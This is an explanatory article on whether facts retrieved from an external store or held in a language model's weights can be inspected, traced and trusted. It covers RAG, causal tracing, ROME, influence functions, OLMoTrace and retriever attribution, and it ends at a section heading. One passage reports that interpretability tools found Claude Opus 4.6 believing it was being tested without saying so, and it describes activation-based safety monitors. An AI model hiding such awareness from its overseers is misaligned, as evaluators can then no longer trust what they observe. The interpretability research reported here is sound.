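# Retrieved knowledge and knowledge in model weights: which can be inspected, traced and trusted

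## Facts in the weights and facts in a readable store

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Predicting text well requires many facts, so a trained model can answer questions about geography or chemistry without consulting any outside text. Researchers call this knowledge in the weights parametric memory.

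The alternative is an external store, a collection of entries outside the weights that a model can search while answering. An entry can be a passage from an encyclopedia, a single sentence, or a triple, which is a fact in the form subject, relation, object (Uganda, capital, Kampala). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches entries and adds them to the model's input before the model generates text. Engineers adopt RAG for fresher information and fewer invented facts, but also for oversight. People can read the store but not the weights, so an answer that comes from the store ought to be easier to inspect, trace, correct and trust. How far this holds depends on how the system uses the entries to produce the answer.

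### One question by two routes

When a language model answers "What is the capital of Uganda?" from its weights alone, it first splits the question into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention components move information between token positions, and feed-forward components transform the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a well-trained model, the first token of "Kampala" gets the highest probability.

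The model stores the capital of Uganda across many weights that also help produce other answers, and no line in the network states it. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes rival hypotheses about whether feed-forward or attention components matter more for storing facts. If the model had answered "Entebbe", from which the British governed Uganda until 1962, a user would have had nowhere to look for the source of the mistake.

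The RAG route has more visible parts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their store was the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Before any question arrived, a document encoder (a small neural network) turned each passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$. When a question $x$ comes in, a query encoder turns it into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$ of the same length. The retriever, the component that scores entries against a query and returns the best matches, multiplies the two vectors together number by number and adds up the products. A higher total means a higher probability for that passage:

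$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

The system keeps the top few passages (five or ten during training) and hands each of them, joined to the question, to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. In this case the generator was BART-large, a model with 400 million weights. It produces a probability for each possible answer $y$ given each passage, and the system adds these up, weighting each passage by its retrieval probability:

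$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

For example, suppose the retriever returns a passage about modern Kampala with probability 0.7 and one about colonial Entebbe with probability 0.3. If the generator assigns "Kampala" a probability of 0.9 given the Kampala passage and 0.5 given the Entebbe passage, the overall probability of "Kampala" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. RAG-Token, a variant of the system, repeats this calculation for every token of the answer, so different words can draw on different passages.

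Present-day systems are usually simpler. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025) describes the typical pipeline as putting the retrieved documents and an instruction into a single prompt, which the language model responds to as a whole. A single prompt lacks the 2020 formula's separate term for each passage, from which one can calculate how much that passage contributed to the total. Finding out which passage mattered therefore requires another method.

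### What the early papers claimed

A few months before the RAG paper, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) argued in *REALM* against relying on weights alone. A network stores its knowledge implicitly, they wrote, and has to grow ever larger to cover more facts. To capture knowledge "in a more modular and interpretable way", they trained a retriever together with the language model from pretraining onward. The model learned by filling in hidden words using documents it had looked up. An operator can replace the store in a modular system without changing the network, and an observer can see what knowledge the model drew on in an interpretable one.

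Lewis and colleagues named two open problems for models that rely on their weights: giving provenance for their decisions (where a claim in an answer came from) and updating their knowledge of the world. A store of raw text would help with both, since people could read it and write to it. They said only that its readability was "lending a form of interpretability to our model", without specifying which form.

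"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether replacing the store updates a system's answers without retraining. The test used 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The same trained system answered questions such as who was the President of Peru, using a store built from either the 2016 or the 2018 Wikipedia. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 store and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store. When store and year did not match, accuracy dropped to 12% (2018 store, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 store, 2018 leaders). The store therefore determined most of the answers to these short questions. It is less clear whether this holds for much larger generators, whose weights contain more knowledge that could override a retrieved passage.

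The provenance claim got no comparable test. The closest was a check on FEVER, a collection of claims that human annotators had matched to Wikipedia evidence. The retriever's top passage came from an annotated article in 71% of cases, and at least one of its top ten did in 90%. That is a good result for a system given no labels showing which evidence to retrieve for this task. But the figures measure only what the retriever found, and they cannot show whether the generator's verdict depended on the passage.

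The claim has since become common. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) repeats that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and its provenance hard to trace. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, credit RAG with "precise provenance tracking", a much stronger claim than any in the 2020 papers. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, rate external memory strongest in its support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and weights weakest in their support for audit and deletion. They add that external memory depends heavily on how well the store is built and how well the retriever searches it. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), another survey, calls traceability a main attraction of RAG but acknowledges that these systems are still opaque when retrieval fails or when the model overrides what it retrieved.

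### What makes an entry explicit

None of this says exactly what a fact gains by sitting in a store. The most careful recent answer comes from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, a position paper that argues for a shared layer of knowledge outside any single model. They call knowledge explicit when its medium is separable from the system that produced it and when others can read, cite and revise it directly. Knowledge that exists only in a model's weights, or in the passing values inside the network as it runs, they call implicit. Explicit knowledge, on their account, has six properties:

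- It is inspectable: a person or a program can read it.
- It is editable: someone can correct one unit without retraining a model.
- It is composable: units join into longer chains of reasoning, as when "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" combines with "Kampala lies near Lake Victoria".
- It is transmissible to another system, a newer model or a human being.
- It is verifiable, because anyone can test it against new data.
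- It is attributable, because it can carry a record of its source.

Gao and colleagues say that implicit knowledge lacks these properties "or provides [them] only weakly". The qualification matters because researchers can probe a network for facts, locate some of them in particular computations and edit them there. One can also ask a model what it knows, but Gao and colleagues do not accept its reply as a faithful extraction, since a model's stated reasons need not match what drives its behaviour.

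The six properties do not come free with every text file, so the paper also proposes a format for the individual record:

$$\kappa = (c, f, C, \pi, \rho)$$

Here $c$ is the content and $f$ the form (sentence, triple, table row, program). $C$ stands for the conditions under which the content holds, including the period, the population and any known exceptions. $\pi$ is the provenance: the sources, the system that produced the record, and any other records the system derived it from. $\rho$ is the status, which covers confidence, validation, version, and whether someone observed, inferred or only proposed the fact.

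For the Uganda question, the content would be that Kampala is the capital, the form a triple, the conditions "since independence in 1962", the provenance a named reference work, and the status "observed". The conditions keep this record from contradicting an equally sound one that puts the colonial administration in Entebbe. A Wikipedia passage of the kind Lewis and colleagues used has content and form, and its article title and edition date serve as rough provenance. It has no field for conditions or status, so the generator has to get any information about them from the prose.

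Gao and colleagues observe that working systems often omit conditions and provenance. They also warn that their format alone guarantees nothing, because software that merges and summarises records can corrupt the fields. For example, careless merging can make ten copies of one report look like ten confirmations.

Their definition also excludes some stores outside the weights. Several recent methods convert triples into continuous vectors that the network uses directly while it runs, and an operator can add or remove these vectors without retraining. The paper describes this knowledge as separable and updatable but not explicit, because nobody can directly read, cite or revise such a vector. This is true even though the vector came from a readable triple and someone could regenerate it. The triple shows what went into the encoder, but the network may get something else out of the vector.

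Other surveys classify vectors differently. Jia and colleagues list vectors, free text and graphs as forms of explicit memory, and Han and colleagues count vector databases among the stores that are explicit and inspectable. Liang and colleagues separate text storage from vector storage and describe text as highly interpretable. Looking at what the generator receives resolves much of the disagreement. In the system Jia and colleagues describe, fragments of text are encoded as vectors and compared with the query, and the best-matching fragments are put into the prompt. The vectors serve only to find the text, and a person can read every word the generator receives. The 2020 RAG system worked the same way, so its store could be both a "dense vector index" and human-readable. The objection from Gao and colleagues applies when the generator receives the vector itself.

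If a store keeps both passages and their encodings, someone can rewrite a passage and forget to encode it again. The retriever then goes on matching questions against the old wording.

### Four questions inside the word "interpretable"

Suppose, then, that the store holds readable text and the generator receives that text. Calling the whole system interpretable still runs together at least four questions:

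1. Can a person read the entry?
2. Can anyone give the reason why the retriever chose it?
3. Can anyone show that it affected the answer?
4. Should a reader believe the answer?

People can read a retrieved passage without being able to tell why the system chose it. The 2020 system scores a passage by summing the products of two vectors' components, none of which has a named meaning. Saxena (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, criticizes the usual design as a whole because the retriever, the re-ranker (a component that reorders the first results) and the generator are all neural networks whose internal reasoning is opaque. Some retrievers are more transparent. BM25, an older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, so anyone can check why a passage ranked where it did. Using a more transparent retriever can lower accuracy, though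 the effect depends on the task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their neural retriever with BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but BM25 did slightly better on FEVER, where the claims are full of names.

Knowing why the retriever returned an entry does not show that the generator used it. The RAG paper reports, as a strength, that on Natural Questions the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and others from the weights, and the figure does not separate the two. The paper also tracks how much each passage counted toward each token as the system wrote a quiz question from the input "Hemingway". A passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* counted heavily when the system produced "Sun", but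 after the first token of the title its influence faded to about the level of the others. BART alone, with no passages, completed the title from "The Sun". The paper's interpretation is that the passage prompted the title and the weights could then complete it unaided.

A document's retrieval rank does not show that the generator used it, either. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric for how closely a generator's use of documents follows the retriever's ranking, since the two can differ. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that the presence of cited evidence in the prompt does not show that the answer depends on it.

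Part of the confusion arises because "attribution" has two established meanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which point to a source that states or implies the output, from contributive attributions, which point to a source that helped to cause it. The passage on modern Kampala corroborates the answer "Kampala" even if the model would have given the same answer with an empty store.

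Even if someone establishes that the passage caused the answer, the passage may be wrong, or right about another period. If a system copies "Entebbe" from a colonial gazetteer when asked for Uganda's capital today, people can read the entry, show that it affected the answer, and perhaps explain why the system retrieved it, but the answer is still false. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

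Answering no to one of the questions leaves the later ones open. One can delete a passage and watch the answer change without knowing why the retriever picked it. A passage that played no part in producing an answer can still help a reader check it, which may be all that the reader of a reference tool wants. But a corroborating passage that the model ignored would mislead an auditor who needs to know why a system gave bad advice.

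When a model answers from its weights, there is no entry to read and no retrieval to explain. To explain why it answered "Kampala", we would have to find which training documents put that fact into the weights and which weights produced the answer.

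## How far facts in the weights can be read and traced

Some researchers ask a model questions, or record its internal values while it answers, to find out which facts it holds and where. Others search the training data for text from which the model could have learned a particular answer.

### Asking the model

The easiest probe to run is a cloze question, a sentence with a gap at the end, such as "The capital of Uganda is ___". Petroni and colleagues popularized the method in 2019 with LAMA, a test that turns subject-relation-object triples into such sentences and checks whether the model ranks the right word first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, credit these probes with the first systematic evidence that models can recall facts from their weights alone.

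How much a model recalls depends on its size. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained three models on the same text and gave them prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", covering 97 kinds of relation. The model with 154 million weights completed 16.3% of the prompts correctly, compared with 28.0% for the model with 1 billion and 32.4% for the model with 8 billion. Random guessing would score close to zero.

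A single completion, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether a model has stored a fact. A model that misses a capital under one wording may produce it under another. A model that answers "USA" to every question asking for a country will sometimes be right about where a college is, even if its weights hold no information about that college. Chang and colleagues reduced the number of such common answers in the sample of 5,415 facts they used for their later tests.

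The larger problem for users is that a model may answer even when it doesn't know the fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's earlier October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

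A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of these questions correctly than Astra. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 16 questions, and the wrong answers may be worded just like the right ones. The low rates for the Gemini models suggest that parametric memory does not make guessing inevitable. But when a model does guess, the user has nothing to check the guess against. A search of an external store can also fail, but a person can then at least see that the passages it returned are about something else.

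### Watching a fact pass through the network

To get behind the answer, one needs a hypothesis about which weights hold the fact. The most influential one concerns the feed-forward components. Leaving out some scaling, each of them computes

$$m = W_{\text{proj}}\;\sigma\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,x\right)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector. Each row of the first matrix, $W_{\text{fc}}$, works as a pattern that the component compares with $x$. The function $\sigma$ suppresses the weak matches. Each column of the second matrix, $W_{\text{proj}}$, is a vector that the component adds to its output in proportion to the strength of the corresponding match. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the rows act as keys and the columns as values, so that the whole component is a kind of lookup table. On this view, some keys respond to the vector for "Uganda", and their values push the network towards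 "Kampala".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised a way to test where such lookups happen. They called it causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Causal tracing uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token position and every layer.
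2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, then overwrite the vector at one position and one layer with the clean vector they saved. Every later computation proceeds normally.

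If restoring that one vector brings "Seattle" back, the vector carried information the answer depended on. Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the researchers restore the vector $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be the increase of 0.399. Repeating this restoration for every position and layer maps where the information travels.

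Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from them. The researchers did not expect the strong effect they also found in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"). Restoring just the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 points.

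They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention components separately. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They also tried restoring a vector while holding the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, whereas holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference. From these results they inferred that feed-forward components in the middle layers take in the subject and add what the network has memorised about it, and that attention in the higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a more recent model, and found that the gap between feed-forward and attention components was widest in layers 3 to 10.

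Tracing finds information in the vectors of one run, though, and the claim was about storage in the weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts at the suspected site. Their editing method, ROME, treats $W_{\text{proj}}$ in one middle layer as a table of key-value pairs. It computes the key $k_*$ that stands for the subject, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the network answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and changes the matrix so that the key now yields that value:

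$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. Together they make the change disturb other stored pairs as little as possible, though in practice edits still have side effects. On 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. Ordinary further training of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, so the edit's success isn't strong evidence of where the fact was stored. It shows that the weights at the edited site can change the answer, but the old fact may have been somewhere else.

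### Why a fact has no single address

Hase and colleagues tested that gap on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact separately instead of averaging over all of them. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The researchers then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest trace.

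Edits were not more successful where the trace was stronger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised that to 94.8%. At every layer the researchers tried except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

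In case overwriting a fact was the wrong comparison, the team also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer onto the same noisy input that tracing uses. The last gave the clearest relationship, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

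Given this result, causal tracing can still measure where information flows in a run, but a successful edit doesn't prove where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

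Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked more precisely which layers the vectors for a subject must pass through before the model can give the right answer. They studied two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and selected 2,000 prompts for each that the model answered correctly. One was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

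The first of their method's two steps is to find the layer where the model finishes processing the subject. They copy the subject's vectors from the output of one layer into every later layer, which stops any further processing at those positions, and look for the earliest layer they can copy from with the model still answering "German". On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

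Then they look for layers they can leave out. They run a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and fill the skipped layers with his vectors. If the model still answers "German", it did not need Merkel's vectors in those layers. The search starts from the bottom and always makes the longest jump that works. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 produced "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserved "German", and from there the search could move on to layer 8. The paper calls the remaining layers a minimal path because the answer depends on every one of them. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths.

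To find a second path for the same fact, they repeated the search and extended it past the layer where the first path ended.

| Finding of Hochman and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path, counting the input embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
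| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They conclude that the usual picture of a fact stored in a particular feed-forward layer is "simplistic and misleading". Their finding would also explain the editing results, because if the subject's vectors have to pass through several transformations, an edit to any necessary one can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored.

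The researchers acknowledge a limit to their evidence for redundancy. The second paths work when the researchers force the network to use them, but nobody knows whether the model uses them in an ordinary run or whether they are left over from training. Their depth also depends on the intervention. When the researchers stopped feeding Gates's vectors into the skipped layers, the second paths in LLaMA kept roughly the same length but ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. The evidence for distribution is firmer, since most first paths need several layers. However, the method can't distinguish a layer that holds part of the fact from one that only prepares the vector for a layer that does.

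In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Studies of factual recall are partly protected from this problem, because a random network gives no correct answer to restore. But several explanations of the same network can fit the same measurements, and Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

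### Tracing an answer to training documents

Someone who found every weight behind "Kampala" would still not know where the model had read it, and the source is usually more useful to a person checking a claim. In principle, researchers could test the influence of any training document by retraining the model without it and seeing whether the answer changes. Training a large language model even once is expensive, so they estimate the result instead.

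The standard estimate is an influence function. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a text $z$, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. Its gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss would change with a small change to each weight. For a training document $z_m$ and a question with its answer $z_q$, the estimated effect of adding the document to training is

$$\Delta L(z_q) \approx -\nabla L(z_q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

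Roughly, the formula compares the direction in which training on the document moves the weights with the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two agree, the result is negative, meaning the document lowers the loss on the answer. The matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and its inverse corrects for steps of the same size having different effects depending on their direction.

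Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Chang and colleagues wanted to apply the method to a model with 8 billion weights and its whole training set of 365 million documents, about 160 billion tokens. Their system, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length, so that documents with unusually large gradients do not rank highest for every question. It then ranks all the documents by how closely their gradients match the question's gradient in direction.

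An earlier method, TRAK, had looked good at picking the right sentences from a small set with 300 distractors, but it did far worse when it had to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on. TRAK scored 0.401 on the small set and 0.001 on the large one.

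The documents that each method found were judged on whether they state the fact and whether they affect the model. The test for effect was to train the finished model for one more step on a single document and measure how much more likely the right answer became. TrackStar did best at finding documents that affect the model, but BM25, a word-matching method that doesn't use the model at all, beat it at finding documents that state the fact.

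The documents that most influence an answer are often not the ones that state it. Many of TrackStar's top results did contain the fact, but others strengthened the model's predictions about a type of relation, a common name or a frequently mentioned place. For the Uganda question, one of these others might be a list of embassies in Kampala, or an article about another African capital that uses the same phrasing. It would not help a reader confirm the answer, even if it influenced the answer more than the encyclopedia article did.

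The mismatch shrank as Chang and colleagues increased the size of the model and the amount of training text, and it may be smaller still in today's much larger models. The one-step test is also limited because it measures what a document adds to a model that has already finished training, which can differ from what the document contributed during the original training. If 500 documents name Uganda's capital, removing any one of them might change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all of them.

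A simpler approach is to look for matching words instead of measuring influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that compares a model's output with trillions of training tokens. To find phrases quickly, it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at each word in the output and finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one, then retrieves documents containing the remaining runs and ranks those documents with BM25.

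An exact match proves that the words were in the training data. If the matching passage is long and unusual, the model probably memorised it. A match on an ordinary phrase is weaker evidence of memorisation. In the survey's example, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, one matching passage includes "Born on March 30, 1968, in", which on its own could come from an article about anyone born that day. A match also does not show that the model would have written anything different without the document.

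Conversely, the tool can miss a true source because the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code by renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of 7 tokens, but on stretches longer than 15 its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing an encyclopedia article would probably have the same effect.

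The matches can also fall outside the part of an answer that a reader wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B, an openly released model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the verdict. Short factual answers are also hard to trace, because a single word such as "Kampala" occurs in too many documents to identify any of them as the source. The tool also needs the full training data, which the companies behind the leading models do not publish.

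### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers inside those companies can examine the weights and vectors of the strongest models, but their goals have changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into parts that people can interpret and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now puts more of its effort into safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift away from what it called ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

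Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one such tool from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns a vector from inside the model into a written description. The second must rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly.

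During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team confirmed the findings with other methods. Confirmation is necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a person. For a factual question, a description that mentions Kampala would be evidence that the vector carries the answer, but it would not identify the weights that put it there.

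A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. It estimates how small changes to a vector at one layer affect what comes later, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to translate the vector into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar vectors and discarding the groups that give poor readings. Their version more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the country that contains Entebbe, the lens might show "Uganda" in the middle layers before the model answers "Kampala". Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

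*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run short of space. The classic evidence for this came from an early image model, and Cammarata attributes it mostly to flaws in that model's design and to weak tools. He reports that with later design improvements and the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret.

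*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply by testingthewaters (2026), summarises Goodfire's evidence from language models. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written explanations could predict when a neuron would fire. testingthewaters praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, it should become much easier to follow "Kampala" through the several layers that Hochman and colleagues found necessary. Finding the document from which the model learned the name would still require the training data.

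## How an entry is chosen, and whether the choice can be explained

A system that answers from an external store can log the passages it fetched, so we can look up where it read that Kampala is Uganda's capital. But the log does not show why the retriever picked those few passages from a store that may hold millions. To explain that, we need to know how the retriever ranks passages.

### Ranking by words and ranking by vectors

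BM25, the word-matching method, adds up a contribution from each word $t$ of the question $x$ that also occurs in the entry $z$:

$$\text{score}(x,z)=\sum_{t \in x}\text{IDF}(t)\;\frac{f(t,z)\,(k+1)}{f(t,z)+k\left(1-b+b\,|z|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

The inverse document frequency, $\text{IDF}(t)$, is high for words that few entries contain ("Uganda") and close to zero for words that most contain ("the"). The term $f(t,z)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the entry. The setting $k$ makes each repetition add less than the one before. The setting $b$ lowers the scores of entries whose length $|z|$ is above the average $\bar{\ell}$.

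Dense retrieval compares vectors instead. An encoder condenses each text into one vector, usually by averaging the token vectors or by keeping the vector of a special first token. Some retrievers, like the 2020 RAG system, rank entries by the dot product of the question's vector $\mathbf{q}$ and the entry's vector $\mathbf{d}$. Others use the cosine, which divides out the lengths of the two vectors:

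$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Suppose a store has three entries and someone asks "What is the capital of Uganda?" The question's vector is (3, 4, 0). In BM25, matching "Uganda" adds 6 to an entry's score and matching "capital" adds 3. For simplicity, other shared words add nothing and the entries count as equally long. These numbers are invented.

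| Entry | Vector | Dot product | Cosine | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the seat of government in Uganda | (3, 4, 1) | 25 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Uganda is raising capital for a new railway | (8, 2, 5) | 32 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Nairobi is the capital of Kenya | (0, 4, 4) | 16 | 0.57 | 3 |

BM25 puts the railway first, and anyone can see why: the entry contains both "Uganda" and "capital", and the method cannot tell a capital city from money. The dot product also puts the railway first, partly because its vector is long. The cosine removes that advantage and picks Kampala. (Many retrievers scale every vector to length one, which makes the two scores identical.)

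In this example, 24 of the railway's 32 points come from multiplying the first numbers in the two vectors, 3 and 8. Those numbers have no named meaning, so a person can read the entry but not the rule that selected it. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of such numbers.

### Dividing a score among the words

Integrated Gradients is a way to translate such a score back into words. It starts from a baseline, a version of the text with its content removed, and moves in small steps from there to the real text. At each step it measures how sensitive the score $s$ is to each token's vector. With $L$ steps, the credit for token $i$ is

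$$\beta_i=\left(\phi_i-\phi_i^0\right)\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi_i}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the token's vector in the real text, $\phi_i^0$ its vector in the baseline, and each derivative is taken at step $l$ along the way. The credits add up, nearly, to the difference between the real score and the baseline score. If the Kampala entry scores 25 and its baseline 5, the method has 20 points to share out. It might give 11 to "Uganda", 4 each to "seat" and "government", 3 to "Kampala" and −2 to the remaining words.

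The result depends on the baseline, the input that counts as "content removed". Randl and colleagues compared four baselines in RAG-E, their framework for explaining RAG systems. They tested each one by masking a passage's words from most to least credited, and then in reverse. If the credits are right, the retriever's score should change early when the most credited words are masked first, and late when they are masked last. The best baseline replaced every word with the unknown-word token, which *Interpreting Dense Retrieval as Mixture of Topics* (2021) had also suggested. On a scale where random credits get 0, it scored 0.50 for one retriever and 0.73 for the other. Using only the sensitivity at the real text, with no steps, scored 0.21 and −0.18.

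These credits can help reword a question. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) averages each question word's credit over the top-ranked documents, then treats words with low or negative averages as candidates for clarification. In the Uganda example, "capital" might become "capital city".

### Names, keywords and other shortcuts

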